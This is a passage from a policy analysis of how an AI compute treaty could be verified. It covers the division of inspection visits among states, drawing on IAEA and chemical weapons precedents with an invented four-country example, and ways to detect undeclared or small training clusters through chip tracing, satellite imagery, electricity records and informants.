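Two months later, the Russian ambassador Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, welcomed these assurances but did not think they were enough. Berdennikov thought the old system was naturally resistant to politics because the amount and type of material and facilities determined the inspections. He warned that the new one could become a way to pressure some countries and reward others for loyalty. He called two of its factors, cooperation and the IAEA's past experience, subjective because they rest on the opinion of the agency's staff. He considered a third, technical capability, so vague that almost anything could count.

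Berdennikov also worried that intelligence services might use the IAEA to check their own leads, or feed it false ones. Russia wanted the IAEA to disclose where outside information came from and defend it openly before the board. Years later, Russia still rejected such information as a basis for IAEA conclusions about Iran, in a statement reproduced by Iran Watch, a website about Iran's weapons programs.

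Russia has a point about cooperation and past experience, because two honest officials could easily disagree about how cooperative a government has been. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues also acknowledge in *IAEA Safeguards*, which came out of a dialogue between Russian and American experts, that the state-level concept has made it harder for the IAEA to make decisions, manage information and evaluate its own effectiveness. But full disclosure of sources would end most tips from intelligence agencies, and inspectors need those tips most for finding hidden sites.

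Formulas are political too. The Chemical Weapons Convention's maximum of 20 visits was a choice, and it benefits the countries with the largest chemical industries every year. But unlike judgments about each state, a formula is something governments argue about once, in public, before anyone knows which country will come under suspicion.

Some researchers have tried to use game theory to make judgment more like a formula. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016) treats each route to a forbidden weapon as a move in a game between a state and an inspectorate. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2011) divides inspection effort among states to deter violations. Such models make the reasoning easier to check, but someone still has to estimate how much each state would gain by cheating. For AI, that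 estimate would be at least as controversial as the IAEA's factors were to Russia.

### Four countries and 31 visits

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Four states, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Fir, have joined an AI treaty. Alder declares 400 sites, Birch 100, Cedar 10 and Fir none. The chemical weapons ceiling would allow 20 visits to Alder, 8 to Birch and 3 to Cedar (3.5, rounded down), for a total of 31. The other columns show other ways to divide the same 31 visits. The percentages are the chance that a visit reaches one particular violating site.

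| Country | Declared sites | Declared H100-equivalents | Chemical weapons ceiling | In proportion to chips | By judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 400 | 4,000,000 | 20 visits (5%) | 27 visits (7%) | 12 visits (3%) |
| Birch | 100 | 600,000 | 8 visits (8%) | 4 visits (4%) | 9 visits (9%) |
| Cedar | 10 | 50,000 | 3 visits (30%) | 0 visits (0%) | 2 visits (20%) |
| Fir | 0 | 0 | 0 visits | 0 visits | 8 visits to undeclared sites |

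Under the ceiling, the largest holder of chips gets the fewest visits per site. Deterring a single violation in Alder, where the chance of detection is 5 percent, would take a penalty 19 times the gain, compared with a little over twice the gain in Cedar. The ceiling would look better if cheating were widespread. If one site in twenty broke the rules, 20 visits to Alder would have a 64 percent chance of finding a violation, compared with 34 percent for the 8 visits to Birch. But a violator in Alder needs only one site, because the average site there has 10,000 chips, enough to finish the MIRI draft's banned run in 28 hours.

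Dividing visits in proportion to chips corrects this for Alder but leaves Cedar with no visits. At one visit per 150,000 chips, Cedar is entitled to a third of a visit each year, which rounds down to zero. Anyone in Cedar can tell from the treaty that inspectors won't come, even though an average site there could finish the banned run in under three days. Assigning the fractional visits by lottery would help by giving Cedar a one-in-three chance of a visit each year.

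The split by judgment assumes that the inspectorate knows more than states have declared. Alder has continuous instruments at its large sites and has answered every question, so inspectors make fewer visits there. Birch has imported more chips than it registered. In Fir, an unexplained warehouse has just obtained a 40-megawatt power connection. The split is clearly better than either formula if these facts are right, but if a rival of Fir invented the story about the warehouse, inspectors will have spent a quarter of their visits on a false report.

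### Why hiding sites reduces inspections

Suppose Birch leaves 20 of its 100 sites out of its declaration. Its ceiling falls from eight visits to seven. Each site it still declares has a slightly higher chance of a visit, 7 in 80 rather than 8 in 100, while the 20 hidden sites have none. Under the rule based on chips, every 150,000 chips a country hides reduces its visits by one.

A larger inspectorate would not fix this, because inspectors select sites at random from a list of declared sites. They could visit every declared site in Birch once a week and still have no chance of selecting a hidden one. A formula based on declared capacity is therefore a good way to check the correctness of a declaration, but it cannot test completeness, because a state that declares less capacity than it has receives fewer inspections.

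Judgment can do better because inspectors can use evidence the state did not write, such as other countries' export records. The six IAEA factors do not depend only on the size of a declaration, so a state cannot remove itself from the plan by declaring less. Of the two approaches, only judgment leads to any inspections of a country like Fir, which declares nothing.

### A reserve for undeclared sites

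Drafters can combine formula and judgment. The treaty could set aside a fixed share of all visits, say a quarter, for undeclared sites and divide the rest by formula. In the example, that reserves 8 visits and leaves 23 for declared sites. Dividing those 23 in proportion to chips, with at least one visit for any country that declares a site, would give Alder 19, Birch 3 and Cedar 1.

The chance that inspectors reach one particular violating site in Alder falls only slightly, from about 7 percent to 5, and most detection there would come from continuous instruments at the largest sites anyway. In return, no state can shrink the reserve by declaring fewer chips.

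The number of reserve visits matters less than the quality of the leads. Suppose Fir has a hidden cluster and each lead has a 5 percent chance of being the right one. Eight visits would then find the cluster about 34 percent of the time, just above Gan's deterrence threshold. If each lead had a 1 percent chance, eight visits would find it only 8 percent of the time. Choosing buildings at random would be close to useless. A treaty can therefore set the number of reserve visits by formula, but inspectors will have to use judgment to decide where to make them.

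Some rules could limit the bias that worries Russia. One or two reserve visits each year could go to countries drawn by lot, where inspectors would visit the most suspicious building they know of, so a visit would not always amount to an accusation. The treaty could also cap any one country's share of the reserve visits. Inspectors could visit a site because of a secret tip, but they could find a violation only on evidence they gathered themselves. This would protect a state from being found in violation because of a false tip, though it could still face a needless inspection.

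The treaty has to include the right to make these visits from the start. Routine inspections cover only declared sites, and under the MIRI draft a challenge inspection needs the agreement of both the United States and China. If either country could block the reserve visits, they would be of little use in that country or among its allies.

### Triggers that need no accuser

Another way to limit bias is to base visits on measurements. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, which came out of an Uppsala University research sprint in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose an AI inspectorate with a monitoring network as its main layer. The network would draw on power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and information that companies volunteer. As a second layer, inspectors would visit sites in response to anomalies or requests from states, and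 would routinely visit top-tier facilities. Certain computing anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

Their reason is that governments have historically not requested challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. An automatic trigger doesn't require anyone to make an accusation. It is still a formula, but it uses evidence from outside the declaration. For instance, the treaty could require a visit to any building that draws more than 10 megawatts around the clock and has neither registered chips nor another explanation for the power use.

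Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating these triggers for later work, and it will be difficult. If inspectors monitor 10,000 large buildings and 1 percent of them set off a false alarm each year, they will have to make 100 extra visits, over three times as many as the whole inspectorate makes in the four-country example. A government may also control its own grid data, so some triggers should rely on records kept in other countries.

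A good theoretical argument supports publishing the triggers in advance. In Avenhaus's model, once false alarms are possible, an inspectorate that is free to decide whether to check can no longer count on a state to comply. Compliance becomes stable again if the inspectorate always checks, chooses how sensitive its alarms will be and publicly commits to that choice. The drawback is that anyone planning to cheat will stay just below a published trigger, for example by building a 9-megawatt facility when the trigger is 10 megawatts.

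### What past treaties did

The Uppsala proposal is based on a data set of 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two parties almost always inspect each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same data and finds that 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms work this way. In multilateral treaties, an international body inspects in 47 percent of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to coordination, since mutual inspections are manageable between two countries but not among a hundred. They add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

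If an AI treaty began with only the United States and China, these precedents would point to mutual inspection. Each country would choose where to inspect within agreed limits, and the treaty would need a rule for dividing visits among states only as others joined.

Bodies of this kind also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other, and they carry out 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the data. But all ten clauses that forbid interference with another state's satellites and other sensors are in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that a multilateral AI treaty include this protection too, which would be new. The protection would also help with the reserve, because many of the leads would come from those sensors.

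The data only partly support the idea that more dangerous weapons get stricter inspections. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, scored 36. The highest score was 59, for START I. The exact scores depend on weights the team chose, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no negotiated verification protocol, so no reasonable weighting would give it a high score.

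Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the politics of each negotiation. They argue that the American-Soviet treaties were strong because the two sides had equal reason and ability to demand inspections. For AI, they expect rules based on capability to be more feasible for reporting and triggers than for deep access to models and data. Negotiators who want a strict formula for AI would therefore be seeking something that arms control has achieved mostly between two equals.

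### The size and pay of an inspectorate

Existing inspectorates are small. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. An AI inspectorate that visited 1,000 medium-sized sites every quarter would make 4,000 visits a year, not counting any searches for hidden clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable today but labor-intensive and hard to scale.

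Hiring inspectors could be harder than funding their travel. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years and already loses experienced people as a result. An AI inspectorate would do better without such a limit.

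Technicians, rather than machine-learning engineers, can count chips, check seals and replace cameras at the sites that a formula selects. The inspectorate will need its most expensive staff to review training code and to decide which leads deserve a reserve visit. If a treaty left every decision to judgment, the inspectorate would need many more such staff.

A formula, however, will need regular updating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. One visit per 150,000 chips might be reasonable in the treaty's first year but far too few by its third, when the same chips could train a much better model. Analysts who assess each state can adjust as capabilities change, but a formula stays out of date until the members agree to change it, so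 the treaty should require a review of the formula at least once a year.

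## Verifying that a low-capability state hosts no undeclared frontier cluster

Fir, the invented country that declares no sites, would get eight of the 31 visits if inspectors divided them by judgment. They would still have to decide where in Fir to go and what they could conclude if they found nothing. Because inspectors can't observe the absence of a cluster directly, they can only choose a cluster size, work out where in the country one that large could be, and rule those places out.

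Under the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed, 100,000 H100s could match the largest known training runs (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) in 58 days. Ten thousand would need 19 months, and 1,000 would need almost 16 years. A finding that Fir has no frontier cluster should therefore rule out any cluster of more than about 10,000 chips. Clusters too small to declare are a separate and harder problem.

Inspectors would first trace chip sales and transfers, then search satellite images and compare the country's electricity use with its known loads. They would also interview people who might know of a hidden site. Finally, they would visit any sites that remained unexplained.

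### Why hidden sites are the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a chip-based agreement into three problems: keeping new chips out of unmonitored places, finding chips that are already there, and preventing the misuse of monitored chips.

They expect control of new chips to work because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Monitored chips are also manageable, since inspectors know where they are and could have a building's power cut off as a last resort. Neither kind of control depends much on how many chips a violation takes.

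Hidden chips become harder to find as the necessary cluster shrinks, because a smaller cluster is harder to distinguish from an ordinary building and there are more ordinary buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this part of enforcement to fail first. Even so, two of the eight proposals they compared, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, include no method for finding hidden sites.

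If controls on new chips worked perfectly, inspectors would have to search each country only once, when it joined the treaty. That would suit Fir, which could accept one thorough search in return for very light inspection afterwards. If some chips were smuggled, inspectors would have to repeat parts of the search.

### Tracing the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million H100-equivalents of frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to a specific company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, because a hidden cluster can't contain more chips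 than are unaccounted for.

A limit of a million H100-equivalents is not very reassuring, because it is ten times the size of a 100,000-chip cluster. It is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves out smaller chip makers, and most of its estimates have 90 percent intervals spanning about a factor of two. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a correction in April 2026 removed around 1 million H100-equivalents that an accounting error had added to the "Other" category of owners. That is about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for in total.

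Some chips have an innocent reason for not being in a data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. It can be hard for an inspector to distinguish chips waiting for a new data center to open from chips on their way to a secret one.

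The totals also quickly become outdated. Summaries in Epoch AI's *AI chips* from November 2026 report that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in one quarter. At that growth rate, a total of 20.2 million at the end of 2025 would pass 50 million by the end of 2026. If the same share remained unaccounted for, the largest possible hidden cluster would be 2.6 times as large.

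Trade records are more useful for a single country, because other governments hold half of them. Inspectors can compare what exporters recorded sending to Fir with what Fir recorded receiving. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A mismatch like this is an easy way to find leads, though it does not prove smuggling, and one government can't remove it by editing its own records.

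Company records can reveal similar gaps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a frontier cluster. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. If any were, the records alone don't establish which country inspectors should search.

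Inspectors can narrow the search for an undeclared cluster by checking where chips are. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes a study of five kinds of location check. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks, which estimate a chip's distance from signal delay, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. Ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in all of the more than 10 million scenarios the team simulated, though Feldgoise says they have serious limitations. For example, chips in a cluster with no outside connection would not respond to a ping, but inspectors could still ask the last known buyer about the serial numbers that failed to respond.

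### What satellites can find

Data centers must get rid of heat, so cooling equipment is the best clue to them in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also lists rows of backup generators beside the building and a substation nearby. Epoch AI has used such images, along with permits and company documents, to catalog large AI data centers. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that by July 2026 the catalog had more than 60 sites, some still under construction, equivalent to roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. Epoch AI looked only for the largest and most visible sites, so the rest isn't necessarily hidden.

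Koopmanschap and Barten explain how the signs of a cluster disappear as it gets smaller. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs large water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building looks unusual. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

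The table summarizes their findings. They discuss concealment mainly for the two larger sizes, so the last two entries in the final column are inferences from the rest of their analysis.

| Cluster in H100-equivalents | Power before cooling | If nobody hides it | If a government hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Satellites find it reliably | Difficult to hide, but inspectors can't rule it out |
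| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Inspectors can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Hard to distinguish from a hospital or supermarket | Harder still, so inspectors depend on records and informants |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | No distinctive outward sign | Almost nothing to detect from outside |

The evidence for the threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample therefore can't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the method stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at that size, but more effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may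 have better methods than open researchers.

Other sensors can help once inspectors have a suspect site. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but Fir could close its airspace to them. Vibration sensors might detect underground cooling machinery that satellites can't, but someone has to place the sensors nearby. Intercepted communications would probably reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster.

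### Electricity in a small country

A secret cluster uses a much larger share of a small country's electricity than of a large country's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a data center's total power at roughly twice the rated draw of its chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts for each 700-watt H100. At a slightly lower 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 H100s would need 130 megawatts and 10,000 would need 13 megawatts.

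Suppose Fir uses 500 megawatts on average. The larger cluster would consume 26 percent of that and the smaller one 2.6 percent. Now suppose inspectors can match 98 percent of a country's electricity use to customers they have checked. The last column shows how many H100s the unexplained 2 percent could supply.

| Average national demand | Share used by 100,000 H100s | Share used by 10,000 H100s | H100s that could run on the unexplained 2% |
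|---|---|---|---|
| 500 megawatts | 26% | 2.6% | 7,700 |
| 5,000 megawatts | 2.6% | 0.26% | 77,000 |
| 50,000 megawatts | 0.26% | 0.026% | 770,000 |

Records good enough to nearly rule out a 10,000-chip cluster in Fir could miss several frontier clusters in a country with a hundred times the demand. With newer chips, the shares would be around 30 percent lower for the same number of H100-equivalents.

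Assuming a 98 percent match may be too optimistic. Many poorer countries lose 15 percent or more of their electricity to resistance in the wires, theft and unpaid connections. In Fir, a 15 percent loss would be 75 megawatts, enough to power 58,000 H100s, so a national total would be of little use on its own.

Inspectors could check large connections individually. A 13-megawatt load needs heavy cables and its own transformers, which are hard to pass off as electricity theft by households. If inspectors listed every customer that draws more than 5 megawatts around the clock, they could find at most 100 in Fir, since more would exceed the country's entire demand. A small team could visit them all within a few months. The country that uses 50,000 megawatts could have as many as 10,000 such customers.

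Inspectors cannot tell what an electrical load is for from its size alone. Koopmanschap and Barten mention aluminum smelters, paper mills and chemical plants as other steady users, along with 137 American cryptocurrency mines, the largest using up to 500 megawatts. In a small country, however, most large customers are well known. Fir's unexplained warehouse would be an obvious place to start, because its new 40-megawatt connection could run about 31,000 H100s and would account for 8 percent of national demand.

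Fir's government might own the electricity company and falsify its records. Inspectors could reduce this risk by putting their own meters where power enters the grid. If Fir has four power stations and one line to a neighboring country, five meters would measure the total supply. Inspectors would still need local measurements to find out where the power goes.

A cluster with its own generators would not appear in grid records, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider this an easy way to hide a cluster of any size. It would still leave other traces, such as fuel deliveries. If diesel generators produce about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, a 13-megawatt site would burn 78,000 liters a day, or two to three large tanker loads. A 130-megawatt site would need about 26 loads a day. A private gas pipeline or dam would cause much less traffic, so inspectors should look at those separately.

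Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellite images and power records each miss one hidden site in four. If their failures are unrelated, both would miss a site only one time in sixteen. But an underground site powered by its own gas supply could evade both methods, in which case using the second adds very little.

### Informants and visits

Many people would know something about a secret data center, including the builders who pour its foundations, the electricians who connect its transformers, and the customs agents who handle crates of servers. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programs are likely to be effective for verifying many kinds of claims, including claims about chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

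Suppliers' technicians may be especially useful because they go inside facilities. In one case described by Epoch AI, a broker arranged a $120 million order of restricted chips for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was installed properly. A treaty could require suppliers to report such visits and could give inspectors the right to speak to the technicians.

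Informants need a way to reach the inspectorate without going through their own government. They may also need somewhere safe to live afterwards. Inspectors can protect them by routinely interviewing many people with no officials in the room, so that Fir's government can't easily tell who revealed something. Rewards would encourage people to come forward but also attract false reports.

A visit to the warehouse could quickly resolve much of the uncertainty. If inspectors find frozen fish, they can leave within the hour. If they find cryptocurrency machines that can perform only one kind of calculation, they can confirm the hardware model and rule out AI training. If they find AI servers, Fir has to explain why it didn't declare them. Inspectors would need to arrive within a day or two of giving notice, before anyone could remove 31,000 chips. They should also check the electricity meter's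 history, because an empty hall that was using 40 megawatts a few days earlier would still be suspect.

If Fir refused entry, inspectors could no longer say that it had no cluster, though the refusal wouldn't prove that it had one. Their report should give the largest cluster that could have escaped the search, perhaps 8,000 H100s if everything had gone well, and list any places they could not check. That would be more informative than certifying that Fir had no undeclared cluster, and it would make clear when the finding needed renewal, for instance after a new power station opened or a large shipment of servers disappeared in a neighboring country.

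### Foreign-owned data centers and rented chips

The warehouse might contain AI chips that Fir does not consider its own. Suppose a company from Alder, the example's largest holder of chips, owns 30,000 H100s there and rents them all to a developer in Birch. Meanwhile, Fir's research ministry rents 6,000 H100s in Alder over the internet. The treaty could count Fir's capacity in three ways, and with the illustrative levels used earlier each would give a different result:

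| Rule for counting | H100s attributed to Fir | Resulting level | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | 30,000 | 4: continuous instruments | The ministry's rented chips |
| Who owns them | 0 | None: nothing to declare | The warehouse and the rented chips |
| Who uses them | 6,000 | 3: periodic visits | The warehouse |

If the treaty didn't specify a rule, Fir could honestly declare nothing because it owned nothing, and a neighbor could still accuse it of hiding a large cluster.

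Real estimates for China differ in the same way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. Counting by location instead gives the share of about 10 percent mentioned earlier. The two estimates also use different periods and methods, so the gap isn't purely due to the difference in definition.

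Compute use is the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the capacity available to China, including rented Western cloud services. Adding up chip supplies gave about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and estimating the needs of China's AI industry gave about 2.8 million. The second estimate involved much guesswork, so the close agreement may be partly luck. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents from American providers, a range too wide to set an inspection level.

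Counting hardware by owner alone would be a poor choice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so this method would make two of the leading AI developers look minor. Ownership also doesn't give the owner's government control of a building abroad. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) finds that Swiss companies occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position linked to its companies and four to its territory. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither company ties nor territory establishes government control by itself.

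Location should determine the inspection level of a physical site, because inspectors need permission from the government whose territory they enter. The warehouse in Fir would be at level 4 whoever owned it. Fir would have to admit the inspectors, but Alder should make the owner hand over its logs, and Birch should be responsible for what its developer trains. The level would apply only to the warehouse, so Fir's universities would not face extra visits just because the government had attracted a foreign investor.

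The ministry's rented chips need different checks. On MIRI's assumptions, 6,000 H100s could finish the draft's banned run in 46 hours. Even a perfect search of Fir would find nothing, so inspectors would have to get the evidence from the cloud company in Alder. The treaty should require cloud companies to verify who their large customers are, report how much capacity each one rents, and let inspectors check those customers' jobs. As with owners who split up their clusters, the treaty body would have to add up each customer's use across companies.

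A ChinaTalk article in the same series argues that the US government needs customer-identity rules of this kind to know how China uses compute. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include them. Customers could still hide behind shell companies, and providers outside the treaty might not cooperate. A finding about Fir should therefore cover the compute on its territory separately from the compute its organizations can rent, since the evidence for the two could differ greatly in quality.

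### The IAEA's small quantities protocol

Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide how much to ask of countries with almost nothing to inspect. Since the 1970s, the IAEA has offered them a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed rules in a normal safeguards agreement. A country could qualify if it had no more than one kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or ten tonnes of natural uranium, and kept no nuclear material in a reactor or other nuclear facility. (The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.)

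Under the protocol's original text, such a country did not have to give the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material, and the IAEA could not carry out its usual inspections. If the country built a nuclear facility, it had to give notice only six months before nuclear material arrived there. These exemptions saved a great deal of work in dozens of countries where inspectors would have found little. But the IAEA had to rely on each country's own claim that it qualified, because the protocol suspended the reports and visits that could have shown otherwise.

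In September 2005, the IAEA's Board of Governors concluded that the small quantities protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system and changed its standard text. A country that has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one cannot use the revised protocol. Countries that do use it must submit an initial report on their nuclear material and give early notice of plans for a facility, and the IAEA regains the right to inspect them. They are still spared much of the routine work of safeguards.

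The Board could not impose the new text on countries that already had the old one. Each had to agree to the change, and some took many years. Saudi Arabia kept its original protocol while it built its first research reactor and gave up the protocol only in 2024.

An AI treaty can exempt Fir from routine visits without repeating the original mistake. Fir should still file a signed declaration that it has no clusters above the threshold, share its trade and large-customer electricity records, and accept visits when something appears inconsistent with the declaration. These duties would be a small burden if it had nothing to declare. The treaty should include them from the beginning, because a country that already has a full exemption has little reason to give it up.

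The exemption should end when someone decides to build a large data center, rather than when the chips arrive. Reactors take years to build, but in 2024 xAI brought a cluster of 100,000 chips into operation in about four months. Six months' notice before the first chip delivery would give inspectors plenty of time to prepare. If construction could begin before anyone gave notice, inspectors might first learn of the site from a satellite image, after the cooling towers had been built.

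## Finding clusters too small to be declared

Even a thorough search of Fir could miss a cluster of several thousand H100s, and smaller ones are harder to find. Small clusters matter because someone could, in principle, spread a large training run over many sites that each fall below the declaration threshold. Inspectors can't recognize sites that small in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten expected electricity records to be little help either, because a 100-chip cluster draws about as much power as a mid-size business, and the United States has millions of those.

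Parshall's November 2026 study of the US power grid gives more reason for hope. Assuming that utilities share their data with inspectors, it calculates how many buildings the inspectors would have to visit to find at least one site in a secret network.

### What a small cluster looks like on a meter

Parshall begins with 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unregistered. The chips and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling raises that to about 26. An average American household draws 1.2 kilowatts, so the cluster uses as much electricity as about 20 homes. In a house, it would probably also need a second air conditioner running all year. Parshall therefore rules out homes and looks only at commercial and industrial customers.

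A cluster with its own business meter would stand out because it runs day and night. The usual measure of how steadily a customer uses power is the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. It is around 0.5 for a typical business that closes in the evening and close to 1 for a training cluster. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, but few of them use power as steadily as a training cluster. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

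Utilities have found hidden loads of about this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. BC Hydro, the province's utility, cut the theft by more than 80 percent. It used smart meters, and later also compared the power entering each part of the network with the power its customers paid for. That comparison reveals only electricity that nobody pays for, so it would miss a cluster inside a larger business that pays its bills.

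Parshall treats finding clusters this small as the main problem, and assumes that a cluster goes unnoticed if it uses less than a fifth of its host's electricity. To hide 16 H100s, a host must average at least 128 kilowatts, and about 235,000 American sites use that much.

### How many visits it would take

Meters can't show which of those 235,000 sites has a cluster, so inspectors would choose sites at random. Parshall aims for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site with a cluster within two years, about as long as a secret run would be worth continuing under a MIRI-style halt.

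| Size of the training run | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year if inspectors know the size of the sites | Visits a year if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The last column is more realistic, because inspectors would rarely know whether to look for 16 chips or 2,000. They would have to plan for every size at once, including small clusters inside very large factories.

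The sampling formula used earlier to divide visits among countries reproduces the middle row. With 131 sites among 235,000, a random visit has about one chance in 1,800 of reaching one. Inspectors who make 2,650 visits a year make 5,300 in two years, so their chance of reaching at least one site is 1 − (1 − 131/235,000)⁵³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Visiting only 2.3 percent of the buildings is enough because the inspectors need to find just one of the 131 sites to catch the violator.

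The number of visits needed per year hardly depends on the two-year period. A violator who wanted the model in one year would need about twice as many sites, so each visit would be twice as likely to reach one. Inspectors would then need half as many visits in half the time.

### Why more sites can be easier to find

Splitting a run among more sites gives inspectors more chances to find the network. If the violator in the middle row had to use 298 sites of 16 chips instead of 131, inspectors would need under 1,200 visits a year, down from about 2,650.

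Having more sites makes one easier to find only if the sites stay the same size. Smaller sites fit inside many more buildings, which can outweigh the increase in their number. According to Parshall, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could use 18 sites of 128 chips, and finding one would take about 1,630 visits a year. Sixteen-chip sites would be seven times as numerous but could be in about eleven times as many buildings, so they are harder to find. A single site with 2,048 chips would be easiest to find, at about 330 visits a year, because fewer than a thousand American sites use enough electricity to hide it.

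Random visits are least likely to catch small runs, because these need so few sites. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's training compute, each visit has one chance in 18,000 of finding a site. Parshall's calculations stop there, but the MIRI draft bans runs ten times smaller. A run just above its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only one or two 16-chip sites for about two years. By the same method, inspectors would need to make roughly 90,000 to 110,000 visits a year, which no inspectorate could do. Random visits could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but could not enforce MIRI's.

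### Whether anyone could make that many visits

Parshall compares these numbers with inspections by OSHA, the US federal workplace-safety agency, which carried out 30,283 in the 2025 fiscal year with about 1,270 enforcement staff and a budget of $243 million. That is about 24 inspections per employee and $8,000 per inspection. At the same rates, 2,650 visits would take about 110 people and $21 million a year, while 24,000 would take about 1,000 people and $190 million.

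OSHA's inspection numbers are falling, though. It planned 20,855 inspections for 2026 and 22,040 for 2027, so looking for a 10²⁵ run would take more visits than the agency now expects to make. An international body would be smaller still. The IAEA carries out just over 3,000 verification activities a year worldwide. If inspectors made 3,000 visits a year in the United States alone, they would have a 97 percent chance of finding a 10²⁶ network but only a 29 percent chance of finding a 10²⁵ one. Both figures assume that the inspectors know the size of the sites.

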